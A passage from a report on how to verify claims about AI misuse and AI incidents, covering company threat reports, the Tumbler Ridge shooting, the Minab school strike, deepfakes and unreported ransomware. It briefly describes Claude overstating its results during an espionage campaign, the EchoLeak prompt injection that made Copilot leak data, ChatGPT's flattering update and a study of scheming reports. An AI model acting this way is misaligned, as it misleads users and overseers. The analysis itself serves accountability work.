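| Anthropic, September 2026 | Internet addresses, Telegram IDs, names of malware | Microsoft's July 2026 report on one of the methods; earlier reporting on the Russian group Midnight Blizzard | Targets and stolen records for some cases |

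OpenAI's propaganda cases are the easiest to check, because the propaganda is posted publicly. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) reproduces six posts by six accounts on X that match comments from a single ChatGPT account. Anyone can confirm that such posts exist, but only OpenAI can confirm that ChatGPT wrote them.

Outside support has the same limit in the hacking cases. Anthropic says the Russian-speaking group it caught used a method that Microsoft has described, in which attackers use hotel Wi-Fi to steal data and deliver malware. Microsoft's report makes Anthropic's account of the attacks more credible, but as Anthropic presents it, the report covers only the method, not the use of Claude.

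Hansen repeated Google's finding that attackers had begun to use malware that calls on a language model, but did not name the malware or any victims. Google has an advantage here because other firms can examine such malware if it turns up on a victim's computer. Google's March 2026 ransomware report also gave more informative numbers, as shares of the cases that Mandiant had investigated.

Anthropic's reporting improved considerably between its two reports. An Associated Press story carried by WDBO noted that the September 2026 report included snippets of malicious code and prompts. Even so, The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". That complaint is too sweeping, because the report includes indicators that outsiders can check, but it is fair about most of the victims, whom the report identifies only by descriptions such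 as "an airline" or "a North African government technology authority". Anthropic has good reasons not to name them, since they did nothing wrong and may face lawsuits. OpenAI's propaganda cases have audiences more than victims, so there may be nobody to name.

None of the counts measures how common misuse is. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It is unclear how many attackers were behind them, because GTG-1002 alone used many accounts. Nobody knows how much misuse Anthropic missed. Anthropic also improved its detection after the espionage campaign, which would raise the number of bans even if misuse stayed the same. It says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse", so they aren't a representative sample.

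### Do companies overstate the threat?

Daniel Card, a security researcher, called the espionage report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Others suspected a political aim. When US senator Chris Murphy responded to the report by calling for regulation, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Murphy was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", The Stack reported. Regulatory capture here means steering the government towards rules that hurt one's competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has made the same accusation against Anthropic and repeated it in August, according to Fortune (2026).

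Anthropic did have something to gain. In the report, it advises security teams to adopt AI for defence, which it sells. Graham used the case to argue for government testing of models and for restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic also accuses two Chinese competitors, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The critics had interests too, since Meta competed with Anthropic and LeCun feared that new rules would shut out openly released models. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, has defended transparency rules by arguing that thresholds would protect start-ups, according to The Decoder.

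The company's interests can't show whether its claims are false, but the text of its report offers some clues. A company that wanted only to advertise would probably have left out that a simple cover story had fooled its model, that the model invented results and that most of the attacks failed. These admissions make outright invention unlikely. They are weaker evidence against exaggeration, because a report that a product is dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Even if each fact was right, the emphasis was exaggerated. The summary's phrase "without substantial human intervention" is hard to reconcile with a campaign in which people built the framework, picked the targets and approved each major step.

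OpenAI has tended to stress the opposite, stating in its October 2025 overview that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. That conclusion also suits OpenAI, which sells the models, and outsiders can't check it any more easily. Similarly, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that only one of its misuse cases, which involved illicit copying, concerned its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, but it may have missed others.

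### Do companies disclose too little?

The opposite suspicion is that companies keep quiet to avoid blame. The best-known test of this is the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. An 18-year-old killed two family members at home and six people at a school, according to DW. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI's misuse detection had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and that OpenAI had banned it without telling the police. About a dozen employees had debated whether to act, The Standard reported, citing the Wall Street Journal.

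OpenAI said the account hadn't met its threshold for a referral, but news reports quote that threshold differently. The Standard quotes it as a "credible or imminent plan" for serious physical harm, while Seek Your Sounds quotes "an imminent and credible risk". A credible plan with no date would meet only the first version. Outsiders can't check whether the account met either version because the conversations aren't public.

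The shooting had not yet happened when OpenAI made its decision in June 2025, so fear of being sued over it can't explain the decision. OpenAI said it was cautious because needless referrals cause distress, for instance when police turn up at a user's home. That concern is legitimate, since a company with very many users could send the police many false alarms even if it misjudged only a tiny share of them.

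Events in the days after the attack fit the suspicion better. The provincial government says that OpenAI's representatives attended a scheduled meeting with its officials on 11 February without mentioning the account, then asked the next day for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Those representatives may not have known about the account. The RCMP has confirmed that OpenAI contacted it only after the shooting (Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026). The public found out from the press later in February.

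OpenAI then disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban. According to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026), the company discovered this only when the RCMP released the attacker's name. Neither OpenAI, which had the conversations, nor the police, who had the attacker's identity, could see the whole case alone.

OpenAI has since said that it would refer the first account to the police if it found the account today, according to a reposted press report, *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. Fortune (2026) reported that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". The New York Times (2026) counted 37 lawsuits filed by survivors and victims' families by early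 September. The plaintiffs contend that a warning could have prevented the attack, but no court has yet ruled on that claim.

The case is strong evidence that a company can know about a serious threat for months while the public record shows nothing. It provides little evidence about motive and can't show how often this happens. The account came to light because its owner later killed people. OpenAI may have banned many similar accounts whose owners harmed nobody, or a few whose owners did harm that nobody has connected to ChatGPT.

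Both suspicions can also be true at once. A company can promote a dramatic case in which it caught foreign spies and stay quiet about one in which it failed to act. It can even do both in one report, by running a bold headline and giving little evidence for it.

### What an outside investigator could check

Companies can't simply publish their logs, which may contain victims' stolen data, private conversations and working attack code. They could show them to investigators who agree to keep the details confidential. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that public information is not enough to explain incidents that involve agents. They recommend that developers keep activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools an agent used, and provide them to investigators on request. With that access, an investigator could test most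 of the disputed claims about GTG-1002:

- To find out whether an intrusion succeeded, compare the times of Claude's commands with the victim's server logs.
- To measure Claude's share of the work, define a unit of work, then count who did what in a random sample of sessions.
- To measure how often Claude overstated its results, compare each success it announced with the data that the tool returned.
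- To test the link to China, compare the group's network with records held by governments and other companies.

Some outsiders may already have part of this evidence. Graham testified that Anthropic had shared technical indicators with other AI developers under existing agreements. If one of those developers said publicly that the indicators matched attacks on its own systems, that would corroborate Anthropic's account of the campaign without anyone revealing a victim's name.

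The choice of cases matters as much as access to them. An investigator who sees only cases the company picked can verify those but can't tell how typical they are. A random sample would be more useful. If a reviewer checked 100 randomly chosen accounts from the 832 that Anthropic banned and found no mistakes, the error rate among all 832 would very probably be below about 3%. For threats of violence, the reviewer could sample accounts that OpenAI had banned but not reported, and judge whether the company had applied its reporting threshold consistently.

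Sampling banned accounts would not reveal misuse that a company had failed to detect. Outsiders also couldn't tell from the logs whether GTG-1002 would have broken into the same organisations with ordinary hacking tools and a larger team.

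## How can anyone tell whether AI caused the harm?

Logs can establish AI involvement by showing that an AI system was running when something went wrong. AI contribution is harder to establish because it depends on what would have happened without the system, which logs can't record.

### The but-for test

AIID editors decide whether AI contributed by applying a but-for test, borrowed from law. Atherton and McGregor tell them to ask whether the specific harm would "probably have occurred in substantially the same way" without the system's action, output, omission or delegated authority. If not, the system is implicated. They add that this doesn't prove that the system had a technical defect or that the developer broke the law.

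The test works well when the harm has distinctive features that come from the AI. Without AI, Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers might still have made mistakes in their bankruptcy motion, but not the same ones.

Asking whether the harm would have happened without the AI works less well when there are several causes. Suppose an AI tool and a nurse independently enter the same wrong dose on a patient's chart. If either error alone would have harmed the patient, neither counts as a cause under this test, although together they caused the injury. If the harm required both errors, both count as causes, but an AI incident database will record only the AI's error.

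The answer also depends on how narrowly an editor describes the harm. A fraudster who uses a language model to send 10,000 emails instead of 1,000 would have found some victims anyway. An editor might therefore conclude that AI didn't cause the fraud as a whole, even though most of the individual victims would not have lost money without it.

Comparing an incident with similar ones that didn't involve AI helps only a little. For example, finance staff have made large transfers because of forged emails. This shows that such fraud can happen without AI, but not whether a particular fraud that used AI would have succeeded without it.

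### What chat logs show about a suicide

Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide have unusually good evidence of AI involvement, because the conversations often survive. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. Their complaint quotes from months of conversations with ChatGPT and alleges that it discouraged Raine from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. According to the complaint, Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.

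OpenAI relied on the same conversations in its answer that November to deny that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

The logs show what each side of the conversation wrote and when, and can show whether the company's own filters flagged it. But each party to the lawsuit chooses its excerpts, and OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal, so the public can't judge whether either selection is fair. The complaint's counts of how often the chatbot mentioned suicide are also ambiguous, since a chatbot that keeps recommending a suicide hotline would mention suicide often too.

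Even the full transcripts couldn't show what Raine would have done without ChatGPT. A person may turn to a chatbot because they are already in despair, and the chatbot may then make the despair worse, ease it or change nothing. Many people discuss suicide with chatbots, so some of them would die by suicide even if the chatbots had no effect. A log in which a chatbot supplies a plan or argues against telling a parent doesn't prove that the chatbot contributed, but it is much stronger evidence than a log in which it merely fails to help.

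Courts had not resolved the question by the start of 2026. In the best-known early case, Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character.AI and Google after the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, but at that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her lawsuit and several others, before any court had ruled on whether a chatbot had caused any of the deaths.

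A verdict would be informative, but courts don't apply quite the same test as the AIID. They also consider whether the company could have foreseen the death, and many American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation. A company could therefore win even if the death wouldn't have happened without its chatbot.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The evidence for this is very strong, although reports of the death toll differ. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media had reported 168, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175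 in March.

An Associated Press story in Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, reported that the mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. The US State Department rejected the mission's findings. But the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had conceded in May that the Pentagon's own inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev (2026) in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*.

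The US military's use of AI to plan its strikes is also well established. It used Maven, a system made by the American company Palantir. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer describes in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* how Maven combined radar, satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to attack each target, and proposed how to do it. O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with Maven's help.

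None of this shows what Maven did with the school. In March, Central Command declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer whether AI had played a role, citing the investigation.

The first detailed account, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), cited former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign. The school stood in a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard that had probably been on an American target list for years. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and even an internet search would have turned up the school, but analysts missed these signs or failed to update the database. Albergotti called the early speculation about AI wrong. But much of the account uses phrases such as "would have been" to describe how the military usually selects targets, rather than reporting what anyone saw happen in this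 case.

Later reports again linked Maven to the attack. Bloomberg spoke to people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, and EconoTimes summarised its findings in October. Military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven then listed it among its recommended targets for the first day. Some staff trusted those recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm, whose team had lost staff to cuts, did not assess the site.

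These accounts conflict less than their headlines do. Albergotti's sources explain where the error came from, and Bloomberg's explain how it reached the people who approved the strike. Investigators found that somebody had missed an analyst's note about changes at the site and that military systems didn't exchange data, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder.

Reports conflict more sharply about Claude, which the military used inside Maven. The Decoder repeated earlier reports that Claude had suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that a chatbot like Claude apparently had no decisive role in choosing targets, and Albergotti describes Claude as a tool for summarising documents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the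 strike, according to The Next Web.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). That may be true even if Maven contributed to the harm. Software that passes on a wrong label has no engineering fault, but it can still present a school as a target to an officer who has little time to check. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

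A correct record would probably have prevented the strike, because military experts told Albergotti that a site identified as a school would have come off the target list. The outdated record therefore meets the but-for test, but it is unclear whether Maven does. Without Maven, the site would still have been in the records as a military target, and planners might have attacked it anyway. But preparing target lists used to take hours and now takes minutes, according to Bloomberg's sources. A slower process might have given someone time to notice the school, or delayed the strike until later in the war, when the building could have been empty.

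Some reports and records attributed harm to AI with much more certainty. The headline of International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) mentions only AI, although the article's summary describes an unreleased review that reportedly also listed outdated intelligence and reduced staffing. The OECD monitor's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), a software-generated entry from 13 March, states that Maven's recommendations "contributed to a mistaken attack on a school". At the time, the military hadn't said whether it had used AI on that target. The reason given was that Maven accelerated and informed human decisions. By that argument, Maven would have contributed to every strike it helped to plan, whether or not it changed the result.

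A month later the monitor created a second entry for the same strike. That entry, the OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), describes the system as having "directly contributed" to a lethal strike.

As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released the findings that could settle the dispute. It began investigating in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cited CNN. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to hold back the results until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Maven's use in the campaign is confirmed, but the claim that it recommended the school rests on unnamed people close to the review, and whether it contributed to the deaths has not been established.

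### Is the recording fake?

It can be unclear whether a suspected deepfake involved AI at all. In January 2024 a recording circulated in which the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Baltimore County police sent it to two forensic experts. One found traces of AI-generated speech, with background noise added afterwards, and the other found that several recordings had been spliced together.

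Besides examining the audio, the police linked the school's athletic director to the email account that first sent the recording, and found that he had used the school's network to look for AI tools. In 2025, without admitting guilt, he accepted a conviction for disrupting the school. Forensic analysis, account records or a motive (the principal had been investigating him) would each have left room for doubt alone, but together they made a strong case.

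Most recordings get much less attention, and many are only run through detection software. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on material that people had shared online in 2024, using a standard score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The leading open-source detectors scored about 50% lower on video, 48% lower on audio and 45% lower on images than they had on older test collections. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. Both fakes and detectors have changed since, so these results can't provide an error rate for a clip from late 2026, but they show that a detector may be less accurate on new material than advertised.

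A good detector can also mislead if fakes are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine recordings. If 50 of 1,000 recordings are fake, it flags 45 fakes and 95 genuine recordings, so only about a third of its flags are correct. If 500 are fake, 90% of its flags are correct. An editor who reads that "software detected AI" therefore needs to know how good the software is and how the recording was chosen for testing.

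People also dismiss genuine photographs and recordings as fakes. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that AI was used to make a photograph of a large crowd at Kamala Harris's rally at a Detroit airport. The crowd was real, and many journalists and supporters had filmed it from different positions. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit liars gain because true recordings are easier to deny once people know that convincing fakes exist. An editor who believed such a denial would add an AI incident in which no AI was used.

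The Detroit photograph was easy to defend because so many people had recorded the same event. A private phone call has no such corroboration. If only one recording exists, the best evidence is usually the original file, the device that recorded it and an account of everyone who has handled the file since. If the victim of a cloned-voice scam didn't record the call, there is no audio to analyse, and the claim that the caller used AI may be only a guess at how a stranger could sound so familiar.

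### Tests and thought experiments that became events

Some stories about AI describe harm that never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference about a simulated drone that killed its operator for preventing it from destroying its targets. The society included the story in a summary of the conference, and news outlets around the world reported it as a real test. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke". He said he had been describing a thought experiment and that the Air Force had "never run that experiment".

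A reader could mistake the simulation for a real death, and even one who understood that the story described a simulation would wrongly believe that someone had run it. The correction appeared on the society's own page within days, but that does not automatically update copies of the original story.

In December 2026, the OECD monitor's software labelled a UK AI Security Institute network test as realised harm, although the test was a simulation.

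EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, is a subtler case. A malicious email could contain hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private information without the user doing anything. Researchers demonstrated the attack and reported it, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues call this an incident and use it as their case study, but they identify no victim outside the research, so under the AIID's rules it would be an issue rather than an incident.

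Most such stories fail the first check in the AIID's guide, which requires an editor to be able to tell "what happened, to whom, and in what setting". Hamilton's drone story had no operator, date or base to name. An editor could have found that out by asking the Air Force, without knowing anything about drones.

### What an investigator needs

EchoLeak shows that public reports can leave out why an AI system failed even when everyone agrees on what happened. According to public advisories, Copilot followed a hidden instruction, but they don't show whether it treated the instruction as the user's request or identified the real source and complied anyway. These two failures would need different fixes.

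To tell such explanations apart, Ezell and colleagues want three kinds of evidence:

- Activity logs, which should contain the user's request, any web pages or emails the system read, its written reasoning, its actions and the time of each step. For EchoLeak, the key items would be the malicious email and everything Copilot produced after reading it.
- System details, including the exact version of the model, the developer's standing instructions to it, its settings and a list of recent changes. An investigator needs these to rerun the event under the same conditions.
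- Tool records, covering what the system could do with a browser, database or bank account, what it tried to do, and what errors came back. An assistant that deletes a file may have misread the request, or the tool may have returned the wrong list of files.

The details of an incident matter because similar harms can have different causes. Ezell and colleagues give the example of two crashes involving the same model of self-driving car. In one, another vehicle braked unexpectedly, and in the other, the car misread a stop sign. If a database recorded both simply as collisions with the same kind of injury, an engineer would learn little from either entry.

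Public reports rarely contain this evidence, because journalists usually see a log only if a user shares it or a court releases it. The developer's instructions may be a trade secret, and developers have little incentive to publish findings that make them look careless.

Sometimes the evidence no longer exists. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept prompts and answers for 30 days by default and for up to two years if they broke its rules. If a harm took six weeks to come to light, the relevant records could already have been deleted. Some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies kept nothing. Other evidence, such as which accounts a user connected to an agent, may be only on the user's computer.

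The cause of a harm can be uncertain even when the records are complete. A model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its answer. Developers can also struggle to explain their own systems. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI had all the logs and had made the changes itself, but it could conclude only that several of the changes "may have played a part" in combination.

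For Minab, the equivalent evidence would be the entry Maven read, the time and form of its recommendation, and a record of what each reviewer saw and how long they spent on it. The review times would be especially useful. If reviewers spent 20 seconds on the school but 20 minutes on similar sites in earlier wars, there would be a much stronger case that Maven's speed made a difference.

### Grading causation as drug regulators do

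Drug regulators have long faced a similar problem. A patient who falls ill after taking a medicine might have fallen ill anyway. The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, a Swedish institute that manages the WHO's global collection of suspected side effects, use six categories to grade how likely it is that the drug caused the illness. The table paraphrases their main criteria.

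| Category | What the evidence looks like |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, no disease or other drug explains the event, it eases plausibly when the patient stops the drug, and it is a recognised effect; if necessary, it returns when the patient takes the drug again |
| Probable | The timing fits, other explanations are unlikely, and the patient improves after stopping the drug |
| Possible | The timing fits, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event |
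| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible |
| Conditional | A proper assessment needs more data, or someone is still examining them |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can complete or verify it |

The categories don't correspond to percentages, and two assessors can disagree about the same case. But unlike a but-for test, they allow answers other than yes or no. They also separate cases where more evidence may still arrive from cases that will never have enough, whereas "allegedly" covers both.

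Two of the criteria are hard to apply to AI. Doctors can stop a drug and see whether the patient recovers, but nobody can undo a missile strike or a death. The closest equivalent to giving the drug again is the kind of reconstruction Ezell and colleagues recommend. It works for EchoLeak, because an investigator could send the same email to the same version of Copilot. It would only partly work for the Raine case, because replaying the conversation could show whether ChatGPT tends to answer that way, but not how the answers affected Raine.

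The claim to grade for Minab is that using Maven contributed to the strike. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the recommendation came before the attack, so the timing fits. But the outdated record and the failures of human review could explain the strike without Maven. That rules out "certain" and "probable" and leaves "possible" as the highest grade the published evidence supports. "Conditional" is better for now, because the Pentagon has evidence it hasn't released.

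The grade should fall to "unlikely" if the investigation finds that planners chose the school from the old target list before Maven processed it. It should rise to "probable" if the investigation finds that Maven's recommendation of the site led reviewers to skip a check they would normally have made, and that the check would have revealed the school.

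## How many incidents never become public?

An investigator can assess what AI contributed to a harm only if somebody has reported the harm. There are two ways to estimate how many incidents stayed private. Sometimes investigators obtain a nearly complete list of victims, such as a gang's own records, and count how many had come forward. Otherwise, statisticians can estimate the missing cases from the overlap between several incomplete lists. Both methods have been easier to apply to ransomware than to AI incidents.

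### Why victims don't report

*To report or not to report* (Matthijsse, van 't Hoff-de Goede and Leukfeldt, 2025) surveyed 2,685 Dutch freelancers and owners of small and medium-sized firms in autumn 2023. The 2,496 who had never had a ransomware attack were shown a realistic ransom note and a payment website, and 92% said they would contact the police. Of the 189 who had been victims, 33 (17.5%) had contacted the police, and only eight (4%) had made an official report.

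The imagined attack was worse than most real ones, which may explain part of the gap. Excluding any ransom, 87% of the victims who answered the question about costs had lost less than €5,000. About 74% of non-victims expected an attack to affect them emotionally, but only 37% of victims said it had. However, among victims the researchers found no statistically significant link between an attack's emotional or financial impact and contacting the police. The most common reason victims gave for not going to the police was that they had solved the problem themselves or with someone's help (49%), followed by the belief that the police would do nothing (18%). But 61% had contacted a cybersecurity company or IT provider, so those companies' records would include many more attacks than police files do.

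The FBI could measure reporting rates more directly after July 2022, when its agents secretly gained access to the control panel of Hive, a ransomware group, and could see whom it was attacking. According to Rev's *Attorney General Merrick Garland Makes Ransomware Announcement Transcript* (2023), the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said that only about 20% of Hive's victims over the next seven months had reported a problem to law enforcement. This is good evidence because the list of victims came from Hive's own system and didn't depend on who was willing to answer a survey. However, Wray gave no exact counts and didn't say whether reports to foreign police counted. Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023) noted that most of the victims were American schools, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, so the low rate wasn't limited to tiny firms with little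 to lose.

Failing to report an attack can hurt the victims too. Dutch police once recovered about 200 decryption keys from a ransomware group but could give them only to victims who had filed reports, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch police disrupt half of ransomware operations, finds embedded PHD student*.

### Why users and companies keep quiet about AI

People harmed by an AI system may not know there is anything to report. When a faulty model rejects a loan application, the applicant may see only the rejection, whereas someone who receives a ransom note at least knows that a crime has taken place.

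Users who see an AI system behave oddly may not report it publicly. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) looked for public posts on X about AI systems that seemed to be scheming, which roughly means pursuing hidden aims. It suggests several reasons why many cases never appear there: some users don't bother to post, less technical users may not realise that the behaviour is unusual, and confidentiality rules may prevent professional developers from sharing transcripts. Missing reports from developers could matter most, because developers often give AI agents access to valuable code and data.

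Companies rarely volunteer information about AI incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with the reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the event. The companies had reported only 33 of these incidents, or 1.7%.

The other 1,868 were public, since all of them came from incident databases, but someone who relied on the filings would have learned almost nothing about them. The omissions may have been legal, because the law requires companies to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important. For example, a misleading AI-generated image in Google's search results may matter to the people it deceives but not to Alphabet's shareholders.

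Harms to society as a whole were the least visible in the filings. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 169 incidents that involved disinformation or surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem, or concentration of power. In 165 of them, the companies had not disclosed even the general type of risk. The researchers suggest this is because people who suffer discrimination or a privacy violation can complain or sue, which makes the harm expensive for the company, while harm spread across the whole public rarely gives any one person a claim.

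### Which harms are least likely to surface

Mengesha and colleagues sort incidents by how likely they are to reach a public database. The most likely include an American chatbot's shocking answer that goes viral and a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates. The middle group contains cases that somebody recorded but had trouble publicising, such as algorithmic bias that comes to light through a lawsuit, or terrorism-related incidents that governments suppress for national security.

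In one hypothetical case, a credit-scoring model penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language. No applicant can afford to pursue the case, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone describing the pattern. Such an incident would probably never become public, but it could harm far more people than a chatbot's viral answer, so hidden harms aren't necessarily small.

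Even incidents that the press has covered can go unnoticed because of language, as the AIID's search of older local news from Kosovo showed. Similar searches in other countries would presumably find more, but they couldn't find incidents that local journalists had missed.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Capture–recapture, a statistical method from biology, uses the overlap between lists of cases to estimate how many cases are missing from all of them. Suppose a biologist catches 50 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. If 10 of the next 40 fish caught have marks, the first catch probably included about a quarter of the fish in the lake, so the lake holds about 200.

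Meurs and colleagues applied this method to ransomware attacks on Dutch companies from 2019 to 2022, using their lists from the police, an incident-response firm and leak sites. For large companies, the police had records of 48 attacks, the leak sites named 19 victims, and 10 attacks were on both lists. The police therefore knew about 10 of the 19 listed attacks, or 53%. If they knew about the same share of all attacks, the total was:

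*48 × 19 ÷ 10 ≈ 91*

The two lists together contain 57 different attacks, so this estimate implies that about 34 were on neither.

The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- **Every entry is real.** If criminals had invented three of the nine listings that the police didn't know about, the leak-site list would shrink to 16 and the estimate to 77.
- **The researchers matched the entries correctly.** If they overlooked one match because a company used two names, the overlap should be 11 and the estimate 83.
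- **Every attack has a similar chance of appearing on a given list.** This is doubtful for leak sites, because a victim who pays quickly may never appear on one. In Matthijsse and colleagues' survey, only 15% of victims said that the attackers had threatened to publish stolen data, so most of the others probably had no chance of being listed.
- **Being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other.** If victims on one list are especially likely to be on the other as well, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low.

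The last assumption can fail badly, as the incident-response firm's records show. The firm had 11 cases involving large companies, and 10 of them were also in the police records. For these two lists, the formula gives 48 × 11 ÷ 10, or about 53 attacks, fewer than the 57 already known. Companies that hire investigators are evidently also likely to call the police. With a third list, statisticians can estimate and allow for such links between pairs of lists, but they must still assume no further interaction among all three.

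### A double count in the Dutch estimates

Meurs and colleagues' three-list model estimates a total of 138 attacks on large companies, of which 57 are on at least one list and 81 are on none. For medium-sized companies, it estimates a total of 219, with 88 listed and 131 unlisted. These totals are almost certainly too high, because the paper seems to count the known attacks twice.

The paper compares several versions of the model, and one of them is simple enough to check by hand. It assumes that the chance of a police report depends only on the company's size. The other two lists contain 27 attacks on large companies, of which the police knew about 18 and missed nine, a ratio of two to one. The police also had records of 30 more that were on neither of the other lists. At the same ratio, another 15 are missing from all three lists. Adding those 15 to the 57 listed attacks (27 + 30) gives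 an estimated total of 72.

The paper gives exactly 72 for this version. The same check gives 111 for medium-sized companies and 1,182 for small ones, which also match the paper's figures. The figures in the comparison therefore already include the known attacks. For the researchers' preferred version, the comparison gives 81 and 131, but elsewhere the paper treats these two numbers as counts of unseen attacks and adds the known attacks again.

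Fitting the preferred version to the published counts leads to the same conclusion, giving about 24 unseen attacks on large companies and a total of 81. The paper itself also gives reason for caution, because its estimate that 5.3% of large companies suffered an attack over the four years lies outside its own confidence interval of 2.1% to 4.7%.

In a separate mistake, the abstract says that victims reported 41.4% of attacks on large companies and 40.2% of attacks on medium-sized ones to the police. These are the shares of attacks that appeared on at least one of the three lists. The table shows how both mistakes affect the police's share.

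| | Large companies | Medium-sized companies |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on at least one list | 57 | 88 |
| Attacks in police records | 48 | 75 |
| Published estimate of all attacks | 138 | 219 |
| Estimate without the double count | 81 | 131 |
| Police share of the published estimate | 35% | 34% |
| Police share without the double count | 59% | 57% |

Without the double count, about 31% of attacks on large and medium-sized companies were missing from all three lists, rather than the published 59%. The police knew about more than half.

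Even so, the corrected totals may be too low. For large companies, 81 attacks in four years is an annual risk of about 0.8%. A survey by Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, found that 4.0% of large companies had an attack in 2021 and 2.3% in 2022. Meurs and colleagues consider their results close to the survey's, but they compare their interval for four years with the survey's figures for single years.

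The survey may have counted failed attacks and attacks that affected a company through a supplier, both of which the three lists exclude. Alternatively, some companies may pay quickly and tell nobody, which would tend to keep them off every list and make capture–recapture underestimate their number. The published data can't show which explanation matters more.

### Why the method fails for small companies

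For companies with up to 50 employees, the three lists contain 332 attacks, and the preferred model estimates a total of 2,373. (The paper's discussion gives 2,706, which counts the known attacks twice.) Meurs and colleagues judged this estimate unreliable, with good reason. The confidence interval runs from about 1,270 to 7,060, and different versions of the model give totals between 751 and 11,978. The version that gives 2,373 is best by one standard measure of fit, while the version that gives 11,978 is best by another.

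The estimate is unstable because the lists barely overlap. Among the attacks that the incident-response firm didn't handle, 293 were known only to the police, 15 appeared only on the leak sites, and one was on both lists. The two-list method would put the number missing from both at 293 × 15 ÷ 1, or 4,395. If one match was missed because a company was registered under a different name, the estimate would fall to 292 × 14 ÷ 2, or 2,044.

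Meurs told Computer Weekly that small firms are also less likely than larger ones to appear on any of the three lists. Statistics Netherlands estimated from a survey that there were 6,300 attacks in 2021 alone, including 4,000 on self-employed people. Survey answers contain errors too, but this estimate suggests the true number of attacks on small businesses over four years was well above 2,373.

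### What researchers have measured for AI

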